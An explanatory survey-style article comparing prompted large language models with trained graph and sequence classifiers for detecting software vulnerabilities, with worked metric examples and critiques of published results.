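# Large language models and trained classifiers as detectors of software vulnerabilities: what the comparisons show

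## How the two kinds of detector work and how they are scored

A software vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker break a program's security, for instance by crashing it or taking over the machine it runs on. Publicly known vulnerabilities receive an identifier in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) records, which grew by more than 40,000 entries in 2024 (Kaniewski, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025, *A Systematic Literature Review on Detecting Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models*). Programmers have long looked for such flaws with static analysers, which compare source code with rules that experts wrote by hand. These tools miss any flaw that no rule covers, and they tend to raise many false alarms.

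Machine learning offered an alternative to the hand-written rules. *VulDeePecker* (2018), the first vulnerability detector to use deep learning, classified short extracts of code with a neural network, and many others followed. To build these trained detectors, researchers set or adjust a network's weights (the numbers that determine its output) using code labelled vulnerable or benign. Since 2023, researchers have also asked general large language models such as GPT-4, in plain text and without changing their weights, whether a piece of code is vulnerable. A language model used this way is a prompted model. Published comparisons disagree about which kind of detector does better, partly because of how each kind works and what the scores measure.

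### A flaw and its repair

The C function below receives a name from outside the program and copies it into a 16-byte buffer, a fixed-size block of memory.

```c
int read_name(const char *input, size_t len)
{
    char name[16];
    memcpy(name, input, len);
    return store_name(name, len);
}
```

The call to `memcpy` copies `len` bytes whether or not they fit. If an attacker sends 200 bytes, the last 184 land in memory beyond the buffer, where they can overwrite other data or the address at which the program is to continue. The repair takes two lines:

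```c
int read_name(const char *input, size_t len)
{
    char name[16];
    if (len > sizeof(name))
        return -1;
    memcpy(name, input, len);
    return store_name(name, len);
}
```

The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue that sorts vulnerabilities by type, lists this kind of flaw as CWE-787, out-of-bounds write. *Learning-based Models for Vulnerability Detection* (Ni, Shen et al., 2024) sorts the CWE types into seven broader groups. It puts CWE-787 under input validation and representation, unchecked return values (CWE-252) under API abuse, deadlocks (CWE-833) under time and state, and NULL pointer dereferences (CWE-476), in which a program follows a pointer that points to nothing, under code quality.

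Real repairs are often just as small. *Distinguishing Look-Alike Innocent and Vulnerable Code by Subtle Semantic Representation Learning* (Ni, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) examined 10,900 vulnerable functions in Big-Vul, a widely used dataset, and found that 52.6% of them could be repaired by changing at most five lines. One of the paper's cases, CVE-2017-12894 in the network tool tcpdump, closely resembles `read_name`. A condition fails to test the length of an address, and the program reads past the end of it. Because the vulnerable and repaired versions of a function can look so alike, some later studies use paired tests, which a detector passes only if it flags the vulnerable version and clears the repaired one.

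The reasoning can be much harder than in `read_name`. *Deep Learning based Vulnerability Detection* (Chakraborty, Krishna and colleagues, 2020) shows a flaw in the Linux point-to-point protocol daemon, CVE-2020-8597, where the programmer had written a length check. The function first rejects any input for which `vallen` exceeds `len`. It then tests whether `vallen` is at least `len` plus the size of the buffer. That can never be true after the first test, so the second check does nothing, and a detector that only looked for a check would judge the function safe.

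Most research poses the problem as function-level detection. *Large Language Model for Vulnerability Detection and Repair* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, 2024) defines this as binary classification, where the input is the source code of one function and the output is 1 for vulnerable or 0 for non-vulnerable. In 156 of the 227 studies that Kaniewski and colleagues reviewed, the detector classifies code as vulnerable or not. In 90 it identifies the CWE type, and in 27 it checks for one named type, such as CWE-787. Some studies use more than one of these forms.

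A function's text alone is sometimes not enough to tell whether the function is vulnerable. The first version of `read_name` is harmless if every caller checks the length beforehand, but its text doesn't show whether they do. Other flaws span several functions. In *Toward Improved Deep Learning-based Vulnerability Detection*, Sejfia and Shafiq (2024) tested three trained detectors on such flaws, counting a detection as correct only if the detector flagged every part, and found significant drops in accuracy.

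### Labels from security-fix commits

To train a detector, or to test one of either kind, researchers need functions already known to be vulnerable or benign, and they take most of them from security-fix commits. A commit is a recorded change to a program's code. A security-fix commit repairs a vulnerability, so the function as it stood before the change serves as a vulnerable example. In *Devign* (2019), Zhou, Siow and colleagues filtered the commits of four large C projects by security-related keywords. Four security researchers then spent 600 hours sorting the remaining commits into those that fixed a vulnerability and those that did not, and the benign functions came from the second group. Chakraborty and colleagues took more examples from each fix. If a patch turned the first version of `read_name` into the second, they would label the old version vulnerable and label as benign both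 the new version and every function in the file that the patch left unchanged. Both methods yield a lot of real code, but some of the labels are wrong, since a commit that changes several functions may include changes unrelated to the flaw, as *Structure-Aware Code Vulnerability Analysis With Graph Neural Networks* (2023) points out.

### Trained detectors that read code as a graph

Devign, ReVeal and IVDetect are graph neural networks. They are based on the idea that a vulnerability lies in relations between distant parts of a function, such as where the program receives a length and where it uses that length, and that those relations are hard to see when code is treated as a plain sequence of tokens.

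In Devign, a parser breaks the function into a syntax tree. The function is the root, its statements are branches, and names and operators are the leaves, so the call to `memcpy` becomes a node with `name`, `input` and `len` beneath it. Devign then adds three more kinds of edge between the nodes. Control-flow edges link each statement to those that may run next, data-flow edges link the places where the program reads or writes the same variable, and other edges link neighbouring tokens (words and symbols) in the order of the text. In the flawed `read_name`, data flow leads directly from the parameter `len` to the copy. To tell the repaired version apart, a network has to detect its extra node for the condition, which has one control-flow edge to `return -1` and another to the copy.

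Next, each node receives a vector, a list of numbers that encodes its type and its piece of code. The network then passes information along the edges in rounds. In each round, it combines every node's vector with those of its neighbours, using separate weights for each type of edge. Zhou and colleagues used six rounds, so the vector of the `memcpy` node comes to reflect code up to six edges away. The final layers condense all the node vectors into a number between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that the function is vulnerable. During training, an algorithm compares this number with the label and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Because large functions were a problem for this design, the team left out those with more than 500 nodes, about 15% of the data.

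ReVeal, the detector of Chakraborty and colleagues, starts in much the same way and adds up the node vectors to obtain one vector for the whole function. Two further steps address weaknesses that the team had found in earlier detectors. Benign functions far outnumber vulnerable ones in real code, and a network trained on such data leans towards answering "benign". ReVeal therefore discards some benign examples and creates artificial vulnerable ones by interpolating between the vectors of real ones. It then trains a second network to pull the two classes apart. One term of the training error is

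|D(*h*, *same*) − D(*h*, *different*) + γ|

where *h* is the vector of the function at hand, *same* and *different* are vectors of functions with the same and the opposite label, D is the distance between two vectors, and γ, set to 0.5, fixes a minimum separation. Training thus rewards vectors that lie near their own class and away from the other.

*Vulnerability Detection with Fine-Grained Interpretations* (Li, Wang and Nguyen, 2021) describes IVDetect, which uses a coarser graph whose nodes are whole statements and whose edges are data and control dependencies. The vector for each statement combines fragments of the names in it, its syntax, the types of its variables and the statements it depends on. A graph convolution slides a small window over each statement and its neighbours to produce a score for the function, and a threshold set during training turns the score into a yes or no. IVDetect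 can then search for the small part of the graph that mattered most to the decision. The five highest-ranked statements included code connected with the real repair in 67% of cases.

### Trained detectors that read code as a sequence

Sequence models skip most of this preparation. The best known is CodeBERT, which Feng, Guo and colleagues designed for general work with code (*CodeBERT*, 2020). It is a Transformer, the type of network used in today's language models, and has 125 million weights. They first trained it on 2.1 million functions with documentation and 6.4 million without, a stage that needed no labels. They hid 15% of the tokens and trained the network to predict them. They also swapped some tokens for plausible substitutes and trained it to tell which tokens were original. The code was in Python, Java, JavaScript, PHP, Ruby and Go, but not C, the language of `read_name` and the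 Devign data.

To turn CodeBERT into a vulnerability detector, researchers fine-tune it by continuing its training on labelled functions. The input is the function's text, split into tokens, with a special marker in front. Through a mechanism called attention, each Transformer layer recomputes every token's vector as a weighted mixture of the others. The vector for `len` in the call to `memcpy` can therefore take in information from the `len` in the condition above it, although no edge connects the two and the network has to learn the link. After the last layer, the marker's vector represents the whole input. A small classification layer converts it into probabilities for "vulnerable" and "benign", and fine-tuning adjusts this layer together with the weights from the first stage. CodeBERT accepts at most 512 tokens, so longer functions must be truncated or split.

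*LineVul* (Fu and Tantithamthavorn, 2022) starts from CodeBERT's weights and uses a dataset of more than 188,000 C and C++ functions. Its tokenizer keeps the vocabulary small by splitting rare names into common fragments. For example, it splits `unPremulSkImageToPremul` into eight pieces, including "Image". LineVul also reuses the model's attention weights to rank the lines of a flagged function by how suspicious they are.

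SVulD, by Ni and colleagues, targets functions that look alike but differ in safety. Its base is UniXcoder, a relative of CodeBERT that also accepts the syntax tree, flattened into a sequence. The training works on triplets: a function F, a second representation P of the same function, and a different function N. The error for each triplet is

max(d(F, P) − d(F, N) + 1, 0)

where d is the distance between two vectors. It reaches zero only when N lies farther from F than P does by a margin of at least 1. One may doubt how directly this serves the stated aim, since N can be any other function and need not be the repaired version of F.

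### Prompted models

Prompting a model involves no training step. The user writes an instruction, adds the code and receives a text response. Zhou and colleagues surveyed 58 studies and found no agreement on the best wording. Some prompts contain only the function followed by "Is this code vulnerable? Answer in only Yes or No". Others begin by assigning the model a role, such as experienced developer or vulnerability scanner. Many add information about the flaw or the code, such as descriptions of dangerous CWE types or of the data flow extracted by a separate tool.

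A zero-shot prompt contains no solved examples. A few-shot prompt puts several functions with their correct labels before the function in question, and the model picks up the pattern from them without any change to its weights. Researchers choose the examples at random, by hand for a particular CWE type, or as pairs of a flawed function and its repair, such as the two versions of `read_name` labelled "vulnerable" and "benign". Limited space also restricts the number of examples. Ni and colleagues, who compared ChatGPT with trained detectors, could fit between one and six into its limit of 4,096 tokens.

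Retrieval automates the choice of examples. In one version, CodeBERT converts the new function and every function in a labelled collection into vectors, and a program adds the most similar functions to the prompt with their labels. For `read_name`, the search would presumably find other short functions that copy input into a buffer. It is uncertain whether this helps, because a flawed function and its repaired version are similar by any measure, so the closest match may well have the wrong label for the function being checked. Other systems retrieve CWE descriptions or written accounts of known causes instead of code. Few-shot prompts and retrieval both use labelled data, so label errors can affect prompted models as well as trained detectors.

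In chain-of-thought prompting, the user asks the model for intermediate steps before the verdict, sometimes just by adding "Let's think step by step". More elaborate prompts prescribe the steps, such as finding where outside data enters, following it to a risky operation, and looking for a check along the way. For the first version of `read_name`, a model reasoning correctly would state that `name` holds 16 bytes, that `len` comes from the caller, that nothing limits `len`, and that `memcpy` can therefore write beyond the buffer.

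These prompting methods all produce text, but scoring requires a yes or a no. Researchers usually specify the form of the answer in the prompt, such as a single word, a 1 or 0, or an entry in JSON (a standard data format), which Ni and colleagues required of ChatGPT. A short program then extracts the verdict. Some researchers ask the question several times and take the majority answer, for instance flagging a file if two of three answers are positive. The choice of rule affects the result. One prompt in the survey by Zhou and colleagues tells the model to answer "no" if uncertain, which favours missing a vulnerability over raising a false alarm. The operator of a trained detector can make a similar adjustment by raising or lowering its threshold by a known amount, but nobody can predict how much a change in a prompt's wording will change the answers.

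### Fine-tuned language models

Fine-tuned language models fall between the two kinds. They have billions of weights and the broad earlier training of a prompted model, and are then trained on labelled vulnerability data, as a CodeBERT detector is. Some end in a classification layer. Others still produce text and learn from instructions paired with correct answers, a method called instruction-tuning.

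Adjusting billions of weights takes a lot of computation, so many teams use low-rank adaptation (LoRA) instead. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to the attention layers, so only a tiny share of the model's total weights is updated.

Some papers call both kinds of detector "large language models". Kaniewski and colleagues use the term for both GPT-4 and CodeBERT, as does the survey by Zhou and colleagues. In that survey, CodeBERT is the model used most often for detection, with 24 of 92 recorded uses against 9 for GPT-3.5. A claim that "language models" detect vulnerabilities well may therefore rest entirely on results from small trained detectors.

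### Accuracy, precision, recall and F1

A test compares a detector's verdicts with the labels, and each function falls into one of four boxes. A vulnerable function that the detector flags is a true positive (TP), and one that it clears is a false negative (FN). A benign function that it flags is a false positive (FP), and one that it clears is a true negative (TN). The standard scores follow from these counts:

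- Accuracy = (TP + TN) / all functions, the share of correct verdicts.
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of alarms that are justified.
- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of vulnerable functions that the detector finds.
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays low if either is low.

Suppose a test holds 100 vulnerable and 100 benign functions, and a detector flags 70 of the vulnerable functions and 40 of the benign ones. Its accuracy is (70 + 60) / 200, or 65%; its precision is 70 / 110, or 63.6%; its recall is 70%; and its F1 is 66.7%. The table compares it with a detector that flags fewer functions and two whose output doesn't depend on the code.

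| Detector | True positives | False positives | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eager | 70 | 40 | 65% | 63.6% | 70% | 66.7% |
| Cautious | 40 | 10 | 65% | 80% | 40% | 53.3% |
| Flags everything | 100 | 100 | 50% | 50% | 100% | 66.7% |
| Flags nothing | 0 | 0 | 50% | undefined | 0% | 0% |

The eager and cautious detectors have the same accuracy, although the eager one misses 30 flaws and the cautious one misses 60. Their F1 scores differ, but on this test a program that flags every function without reading it gets the same F1 as the eager detector. An F1 of about two thirds on balanced data is therefore evidence of skill only if precision or accuracy supports it.

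As in the last row of the table, GPT-3.5 called every function non-vulnerable when given the plainest prompt in *Large Language Model for Vulnerability Detection* (2024), so its accuracy was 50% and its recall 0%. The accuracy of such a detector is even higher when most functions in the test are benign. Zhou and colleagues tried Devign and the static analyser Cppcheck on code from the QEMU project in a test where a tenth of the functions were vulnerable. Devign's accuracy was 89.27% and Cppcheck's was 89.21%, but Devign's F1 was 41.12% and Cppcheck's was zero because it found no vulnerabilities. Precision also depends on the share of vulnerable functions, so a figure from a balanced test is a poor guide to performance on a code base with a low base rate, meaning that few of its functions are vulnerable.

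Detectors that output a number can also be scored on how they rank functions, which requires no threshold. One such score, the area under the curve (AUC), is the probability that a randomly chosen vulnerable function receives a higher number than a randomly chosen benign one. Li and colleagues ranked functions from the FFmpeg and QEMU projects by how suspicious each detector rated them, and found that six of IVDetect's top ten were vulnerable, compared with five of ReVeal's and four of Devign's. A prompted model that writes only "yes" or "no" gives no number to rank functions by. Ni and colleagues compared ChatGPT with the trained detectors only on accuracy, precision, recall and F1.

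## The view that prompted models match or beat trained detectors

To build a trained detector, researchers must collect thousands of labelled functions and train a network on them, and they may have to repeat both steps for a new language or kind of flaw. A prompted model needs neither step. In *Large Language Model for Vulnerability Detection*, Zhou, Zhang and Lo point out that fine-tuning a very large model takes more computing power than most academic groups have. Farr, Talty and colleagues (2025), in *Expert-in-the-Loop Systems with Cross-Domain and In-Domain Few-Shot Learning*, add that fine-tuned detectors extrapolate poorly to new vulnerabilities and give specialists no way to supply context. An analyst using a prompted model can paste an example of a suspected weakness into the prompt.

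Prompts also carry over from one programming language to another. Many graph detectors depend on a syntax tree, which differs between languages. *Evaluating large language models for multilingual vulnerability detection at dual granularities* (Shu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) left graph networks out of its seven-language comparison for that reason. A general model has already been trained on code in all the common languages, so the user need only change the language's name in the prompt. It can also explain its verdict in words that a developer can check against the code, whereas a trained detector gives a probability and at best a ranking of suspicious lines. When a better model comes out, the user can switch to it without labelling data or training a model.

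These advantages would be useful even if prompted models were slightly less accurate than trained detectors. Supporters of the view also claim that prompted models are at least as accurate, which experiments can test.

### GPT-4 against CodeBERT

Zhou, Zhang and Lo ran one of the earliest tests, using 2023 models. They took vulnerable functions from the security-fix commits of C and C++ projects and paired each with a random benign function from the same file, chosen from those the fix had not changed. This gave 7,683 functions for training, 853 for validation and 368 for testing, half of them vulnerable. The test functions came from 20 repositories. The trained detector was CodeBERT, with all its weights fine-tuned on the training set.

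The team started each prompt with a plain description of the task and added various combinations of a role ("an experienced developer"), the names of the project and file, sample code for the 25 most dangerous CWE types of 2022, labelled functions drawn at random from the training set, and the training functions most similar to the one being tested. They ran the experiments twice and averaged the results. The table gives the main results in per cent.

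| Detector and prompt | Test functions | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, task description only | 368 | 50.0 | undefined | 0.0 | undefined |
| GPT-3.5, CWE examples | 368 | 59.1 | 72.2 | 29.5 | 41.9 |
| GPT-3.5, five random examples | 368 | 61.4 | 80.0 | 30.3 | 43.9 |
| GPT-3.5, five similar examples | 368 | 59.8 | 63.2 | 47.2 | 54.0 |
| GPT-3.5, three random and three similar | 368 | 62.7 | 76.3 | 36.8 | 49.7 |
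| CodeBERT | 368 | 60.3 | 62.3 | 53.3 | 57.3 |
| GPT-4, task description only | 184 | 60.3 | 67.3 | 40.2 | 50.3 |
| GPT-4, CWE examples | 184 | 75.5 | 73.7 | 79.3 | 76.4 |
| GPT-4, five similar examples | 184 | 61.4 | 63.6 | 53.3 | 58.0 |
| GPT-4, three random and three similar | 184 | 59.2 | 60.2 | 54.3 | 57.1 |
| CodeBERT | 184 | 56.0 | 57.3 | 46.7 | 51.5 |

GPT-3.5 still flagged nothing when the team added the role or the project's name to the bare prompt, but labelled examples changed its answers. With the best combination, it classified about nine more of the 368 functions correctly than CodeBERT did, but found only about 68 of the 184 vulnerable ones, while CodeBERT found 98. The lead in accuracy is well within what chance could produce, so the paper is fair to call GPT-3.5 "competitive".

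GPT-4 was expensive, so the team tested it with only four prompts on the first half of the test set. With the CWE examples, it reached 75.5% accuracy, against 56.0% for CodeBERT. GPT-4 found 73 of the 92 vulnerable functions with 26 false alarms, while CodeBERT found 43 with 32 false alarms. GPT-4's prompt contained no code from the training set, only published samples of common weaknesses. If this result held up, it would support the view that prompted models match or beat trained detectors.

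### How far the GPT-4 result can be trusted

Half the test set is 184 functions, so one should ask first whether luck could account for the gap. The standard error of an accuracy *p* measured on *n* functions is

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

which comes to 3.2 percentage points for GPT-4 and 3.7 for CodeBERT. If the two sets of errors were independent, the standard error of the difference would be just under 5 points. The gap of 19.6 points is four times that, and the 95% interval runs from about 10 to 29 points. The errors are not really independent, because both detectors judged the same functions. But even in the least favourable case, where no function fooled both, the standard error is 5.9 points and the interval runs from about 8 to 31. The formula also treats every function as a separate draw, although functions from one repository resemble each other, so the true uncertainty is somewhat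 larger. Still, sampling error alone is a poor explanation for a gap of this size.

The choice of prompt is a separate problem that a larger sample would not fix. Zhou, Zhang and Lo tried four prompts on the test functions and reported the best score as their headline figure. Picking the best of several noisy scores inflates the result. If the four prompts were equally good and each score had a standard error of 3.5 points, the best score would be about 3.6 points too high on average, or less if the prompts tended to fail on the same functions. That explains only a small part of the 15-point gap between the CWE prompt and the other three, so the CWE prompt probably was better on this code.

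It is doubtful whether anyone could have known this beforehand. With GPT-3.5 the same prompt scored 59.1%, below CodeBERT, and the team chose two of the other GPT-4 prompts because those prompts had done well with GPT-3.5 on the test set. Those two scored 61.4% and 59.2%. A user who followed that evidence would have been 3 to 5 points ahead of CodeBERT, a difference of about one standard error at most. The team should have chosen the prompt on the 853 validation functions and then reported its score on the test set, whatever it was.

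The first 184 functions, the half used to test GPT-4, also happened to be harder for CodeBERT than the rest. CodeBERT got 56.0% of them right and 60.3% right overall, so it must have got about 65% right on the other half. GPT-4's lead over that figure would be about 11 points instead of 20, though nobody knows how GPT-4 would have done on those functions.

The paper also notes that using equal numbers of vulnerable and non-vulnerable functions inflates the scores, that GPT-4 may have been trained on some of the test code, and that some of the labels taken from fixes may be wrong. If only one function in ten were vulnerable and the detectors otherwise behaved as before, GPT-4's precision would drop from 73.7% to about 24% and CodeBERT's from 57.3% to about 13%. GPT-4 would still be more precise, but neither detector would seem ready for use.

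### Contest code and real code

In *How Far Have We Gone in Vulnerability Detection Using Large Language Models*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested 16 language models on a wider benchmark called VulBench. Part of it comes from capture-the-flag contests, in which players break into small, deliberately vulnerable programs. Players usually get only the compiled program, so the team decompiled 108 of these into readable code, then cleaned up the result by hand. The rest are vulnerabilities from real projects, with human-checked labels. Each model saw two or five solved examples and answered every question five times.

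The trained detectors were LineVul, VulBERTa (another small Transformer trained on C code) and a version of CodeBERT fine-tuned on the Devign data. On the contest code, the best of them reached an F1 of 0.375, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both scored higher. The open models of the time, mostly derived from Llama 2, scored lower than VulBERTa and CodeBERT. On real code, the language models did worse than the trained detectors, whose best F1 was 0.429. Gao and colleagues attribute this to the language models answering too often that there was no vulnerability.

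The trained detectors were at a disadvantage on the contest code, which was decompiled. They had been trained on ordinary source code, and decompiled code looks different, with odd variable names and patterns left by the decompiler. On the real code they had an advantage, because VulBench draws on Devign and Big-Vul, the datasets on which two of the three had been trained. Some of the test functions may have been in their training data. The contest result supports one part of this view, that a general model copes better with unfamiliar code, but it doesn't show that such a model is better at finding flaws in the code that most people want to check.

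### Choosing the examples

If examples made the difference for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, better examples might help more. Trad and Chehab (2025) tested this with Google's Gemini-1.5-Flash in *Retrieval-Augmented Few-Shot Prompting Versus Fine-Tuning for Code Vulnerability Detection*. They removed all benign functions, told the model that the code was vulnerable, and asked which of four CWE types it contained, so the task was classification rather than detection, despite the paper's title.

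Without examples in the prompt, Gemini reached an F1 of 36.4% on the type labels. Ten random examples raised this to 65.7%, ten examples retrieved for their similarity raised it to 71.4%, and twenty similar examples raised it to 74.1%. Fine-tuning the same model on 2,000 examples, the most that Google's platform guidelines allowed, cost $36.61 and gave 59.3%, less than prompting with two similar examples. Three small trained models all did better than any of the prompts. DistilBERT reached 83.3%, DistilGPT2 89.5% and CodeBERT 91.2%, the last after 40 minutes of training on a single graphics card.

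In the same paper, Trad and Chehab also tested a baseline that skipped the language model and copied the labels of the most similar training function. It got the complete set of vulnerability types right for 41.8% of functions, compared with 48.6% for Gemini with ten similar examples and 17.4% for Gemini with none. Much of the improvement from retrieval may therefore come from supplying a good guess at the labels, which doesn't require a language model to read the code.

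Hannan, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *On the Difficulty of Selecting Few-Shot Examples for Effective LLM-based Vulnerability Detection*, returned to the yes-or-no question and tried examples that the model gets wrong, on the idea that it learns little from examples it already handles. Their program presents labelled functions to the model one at a time. After each wrong verdict, it adds that function and its correct label to the prompt for the functions that follow. At the end, it draws 20 examples from the collected errors. The researchers compared this method with using 20 random examples, the 20 most similar functions, and three mixtures of errors and similar functions, the simplest of which takes ten of each. The table shows the accuracy of GPT-5-mini, in per cent.

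| Test set | Functions | No examples | Random | Own errors | Similar | Best mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVEN, Python | 76 | 76.3 | 78.9 | 77.6 | 89.5 | 89.5 |
| NodeMedic, JavaScript | 189 | 75.7 | 79.4 | 76.7 | 78.8 | 79.4 |
| SVEN, C and C++ | 90 | 53.3 | 60.0 | 54.4 | 56.7 | 61.1 |
| PrimeVul, C and C++ | 200 | 53.5 | 56.0 | 55.0 | 55.5 | 57.5 |
| DiverseVul, mainly C and C++ | 300 | 59.3 | 56.0 | 61.7 | 59.0 | 58.7 |

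Similar examples clearly helped in Python, where they corrected ten more verdicts out of 76. That test set covers only four CWE types, so a relevant example is easy to find. This can't be the whole reason, since the C and C++ part of SVEN has only seven types and gained little. Examples drawn from the model's own errors were the least useful. With them, the smaller Qwen2.5-Coder flagged every function in four of the five test sets. Similar examples raised Qwen's accuracy on DiverseVul from 49.7% to 65.9%, but lowered it slightly on PrimeVul. Hannan and colleagues conclude that models may need retraining or fine-tuning for C and C++. They included no trained detector, so their results show what examples can add to a prompt, but not whether a model prompted this way would beat a classifier.

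The experiments by Farr and colleagues had no trained detector either. They gave GPT-4o Python functions of which about a tenth were vulnerable. Its F1 was 0.151 without examples and 0.183 with five vulnerable and five benign ones. On a smaller set limited to seven dangerous weaknesses, one matching pair of examples gave 0.206. These scores are poor, but the examples made GPT-4o's confidence useful for choosing which cases to send to a human expert. The team measured confidence by the gap between the log probabilities of the model's two most likely answers, and assumed the expert was always right. When the expert took the least certain half of the functions, the F1 with mixed examples rose to 0.771, against 0.588 when the expert's cases were picked at random. Without examples, the confidence measure did no better than random picking.

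### Seven languages, functions and lines

Shu and colleagues made the broadest comparison, using 20,165 functions in C, C++, C#, Go, Java, JavaScript and Python. The benign functions were the repaired versions of the vulnerable ones. The trained detectors were CodeBERT, LineVul, UniXcoder, CodeT5 and its successor CodeT5P, along with classifiers built on three of OpenAI's text-embedding models. For the few-shot prompts, the team used BM25, a text-search formula, to pick the three training functions that shared the most distinctive words with the function being tested. They also fine-tuned GPT-4o by instruction-tuning, so that version was no longer a purely prompted model.

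They tested the models on two tasks. At function level, the model had to classify a function as vulnerable or not. At line level, it received a function known to be vulnerable and had to identify the faulty lines, which they defined as those the repair had deleted or replaced. CodeT5P was the best trained detector on both tasks.

| Detector | Function level, accuracy | Line level, F1 |
|---|---|---|
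| GPT-4o, no examples | 49.9% | 0.331 |
| GPT-4o, three similar examples | 50.4% | 0.605 |
| CodeT5P | 60.4% | 0.484 |
| Instruction-tuned GPT-4o, no examples | 58.7% | 0.455 |
| Instruction-tuned GPT-4o, three similar examples | 72.0% | 0.664 |

At function level, prompted GPT-4o did no better than chance, and CodeT5P beat it by ten points. On a second test set, in which about one function in six was vulnerable, GPT-4o with examples had an F1 of 0.395, compared with 0.463 for UniXcoder. GPT-4o's broad pretraining did not make up for its lack of task-specific training in this test. GPT-4o took the lead only after instruction-tuning. With examples, the tuned model led overall and in six of the seven languages, with accuracies from 66.3% in Python to 80.8% in Go. The exception was JavaScript, where CodeT5P reached 70.6% and GPT-4o 66.4%.

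With examples in the prompt, the accuracy of GPT-3.5 fell from 48.3% to 36.2% and that of DeepSeek-Coder from 50.1% to 38.7%. Both models ended far below chance, so something in the prompts must have led them to the wrong answer. A likely cause is that the search for similar examples often retrieved the other version of the function being tested, which has the opposite label, so a model that copied the label would be wrong. Shu and colleagues split the functions at random within each language and describe no step that keeps a flawed function and its repaired version in the same split. Seeing the other version may also have helped the instruction-tuned GPT-4o, because it is easier to tell which of two versions contains the added check than to judge one version alone. This help would not be available to someone searching for an unknown flaw, who would not have the repaired version.

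The line-level results are this study's best evidence for the view. With examples but no tuning, GPT-4o clearly beat CodeT5P, and even GPT-3.5 was slightly ahead at 0.508. The twin problem is smaller here because the line-level data did not include the repaired versions. But the task starts from a function already known to be vulnerable, and it leaves out every flaw whose repair only adds lines, as the repair of `read_name` does. CodeT5P also found more of the faulty lines (77% against 57%), but it raised many more false alarms.

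Shu and colleagues repeated part of the test on vulnerabilities from 2024 and 2025 to check whether GPT-4o's training data had included the original code. The instruction-tuned model with examples remained accurate at function level, at 78.7%. At line level, its F1 fell from 0.664 to 0.345, and the examples no longer helped. Shu and colleagues interpret these results as evidence against memorisation, but the line-level figures seem to be weak support for that. They did not test CodeT5P or the untuned GPT-4o on the newer code, so it is unknown whether prompting would still perform better at line level.

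### Whether newer models change the result

These results will soon be out of date if prompted models improve with each generation, but the evidence for that is mixed. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 with the bare prompt, and GPT-5-mini reached 76.3% in Python without any examples. The gains on the function-level test of Shu and colleagues were small, however. With the same prompt and no examples, two models trained to reason step by step, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-plus, scored 52.2% and 53.5%, compared with 49.9% for GPT-4o. Greater size didn't help Llama 3, which scored 50.1% with 8 billion weights and 49.6% with 70 billion.

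Other comparisons from 2026 go against the view. In *Focus on What Matters* (2026), for example, Qwen3-Coder and DeepSeek-V3 scored below a trained detector when given four examples. In *LLMs in Code Vulnerability Analysis* (2026), examples helped little and fine-tuning generally gave the best results. But these models, too, are much weaker than the strongest ones now in use. GPT-5-mini, the newest closed model in the experiments described here, is a small model from August 2025, and Hannan and colleagues did not compare it with a trained detector.

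## The view that training on labelled code still wins

A prompt doesn't specify how suspicious a function must look before a language model should call it vulnerable. Adding a few labelled examples changes the model's answers but doesn't establish the right threshold. A trained classifier learns its threshold from thousands of labels, so the threshold suits the code in its training set.

A classifier can also learn a project's habits from its training set. For instance, if callers in a project always check lengths, a classifier trained on years of its fixes might learn that functions like the first version of `read_name` seldom needed a fix. A language model could hardly learn this from six examples in a prompt.

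Trained detectors are also small enough to run locally. LineVul and SVulD have about 125 million weights each and need somewhat more than 6 GB of memory. Ni and colleagues trained each of them in less than four hours on a single graphics card, and each classified 38,749 functions in about 320 seconds. Users can keep their code on a private server, whereas with ChatGPT they have to send it to another company.

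### ChatGPT and five trained detectors

Ni and colleagues ran their main comparison in 2024 on MegaVul, a dataset their group had built from fixes in 736 C and C++ projects. Only 3.6% of its 391,401 functions are vulnerable, so it is much more like a real code base than the balanced test that Zhou, Zhang and Lo gave GPT-4. The team trained five detectors on 80% of the functions and kept 10% for testing. They also prompted ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) with one to six labelled functions from the same project as the function it had to classify.

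| Detector | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LineVul (sequence) | 0.593 | 0.117 | 0.195 |
| SVulD (sequence) | 0.637 | 0.100 | 0.172 |
| IVDetect (graph) | 0.582 | 0.080 | 0.141 |
| ReVeal (graph) | 0.545 | 0.070 | 0.125 |
| Devign (graph) | 0.622 | 0.068 | 0.122 |
| ChatGPT, one to six examples | 0.125 | 0.057 | 0.078 |

All five trained detectors had a higher F1 than ChatGPT. The two sequence models, LineVul and SVulD, scored higher than the graph networks, mainly because they raised fewer false alarms. Devign, a graph network, found 397 of the 628 test functions with the most dangerous CWE types, slightly more than LineVul's 394 but fewer than SVulD's 415. Even LineVul seems unfit for use on its own, since 88% of its alarms were false.

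The paper also gives LineVul an accuracy of 0.962, which can't be right. The scores of the other trained detectors imply that about 2.9% of the test functions were vulnerable. At that rate, LineVul's precision and recall correspond to an accuracy of about 0.86.

ChatGPT's scores come from a sample of 1,039 functions, because prompting it with the whole test set would have cost too much. The results imply that about 24 of these functions were vulnerable. Without examples in the prompt, ChatGPT called almost every function benign and was right 97.7% of the time, which leaves about 24 errors. Its recall with other prompts was 0.042, 0.083, 0.125 or 0.375, which are 1, 2, 3 and 9 divided by 24. With the prompt in the table, ChatGPT found three of the vulnerable functions and raised 50 false alarms.

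The paper's margins of error are too narrow for a test set with only 24 vulnerable functions. It reports ChatGPT's recall as 0.125 ± 0.020, as if recall were a share of all 1,039 functions. As a share of 24, it has a 95% interval from about 3% to 32%. That is still well below the recall of every trained detector, so ChatGPT did miss more vulnerable functions. The F1 comparison is less certain. With the same false alarms, ChatGPT would have matched Devign's F1 by finding five of the 24 functions and LineVul's by finding eight, so its deficit against the graph networks could be due to chance.

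Ni and colleagues tried nine prompt designs, and the one with examples from the same project had the best F1. This fits the idea that project habits matter, but that prompt found only three vulnerable functions, while several others found one or two. A prompt with worked reasoning and varied examples found nine, but it raised so many false alarms that its F1 was lower.

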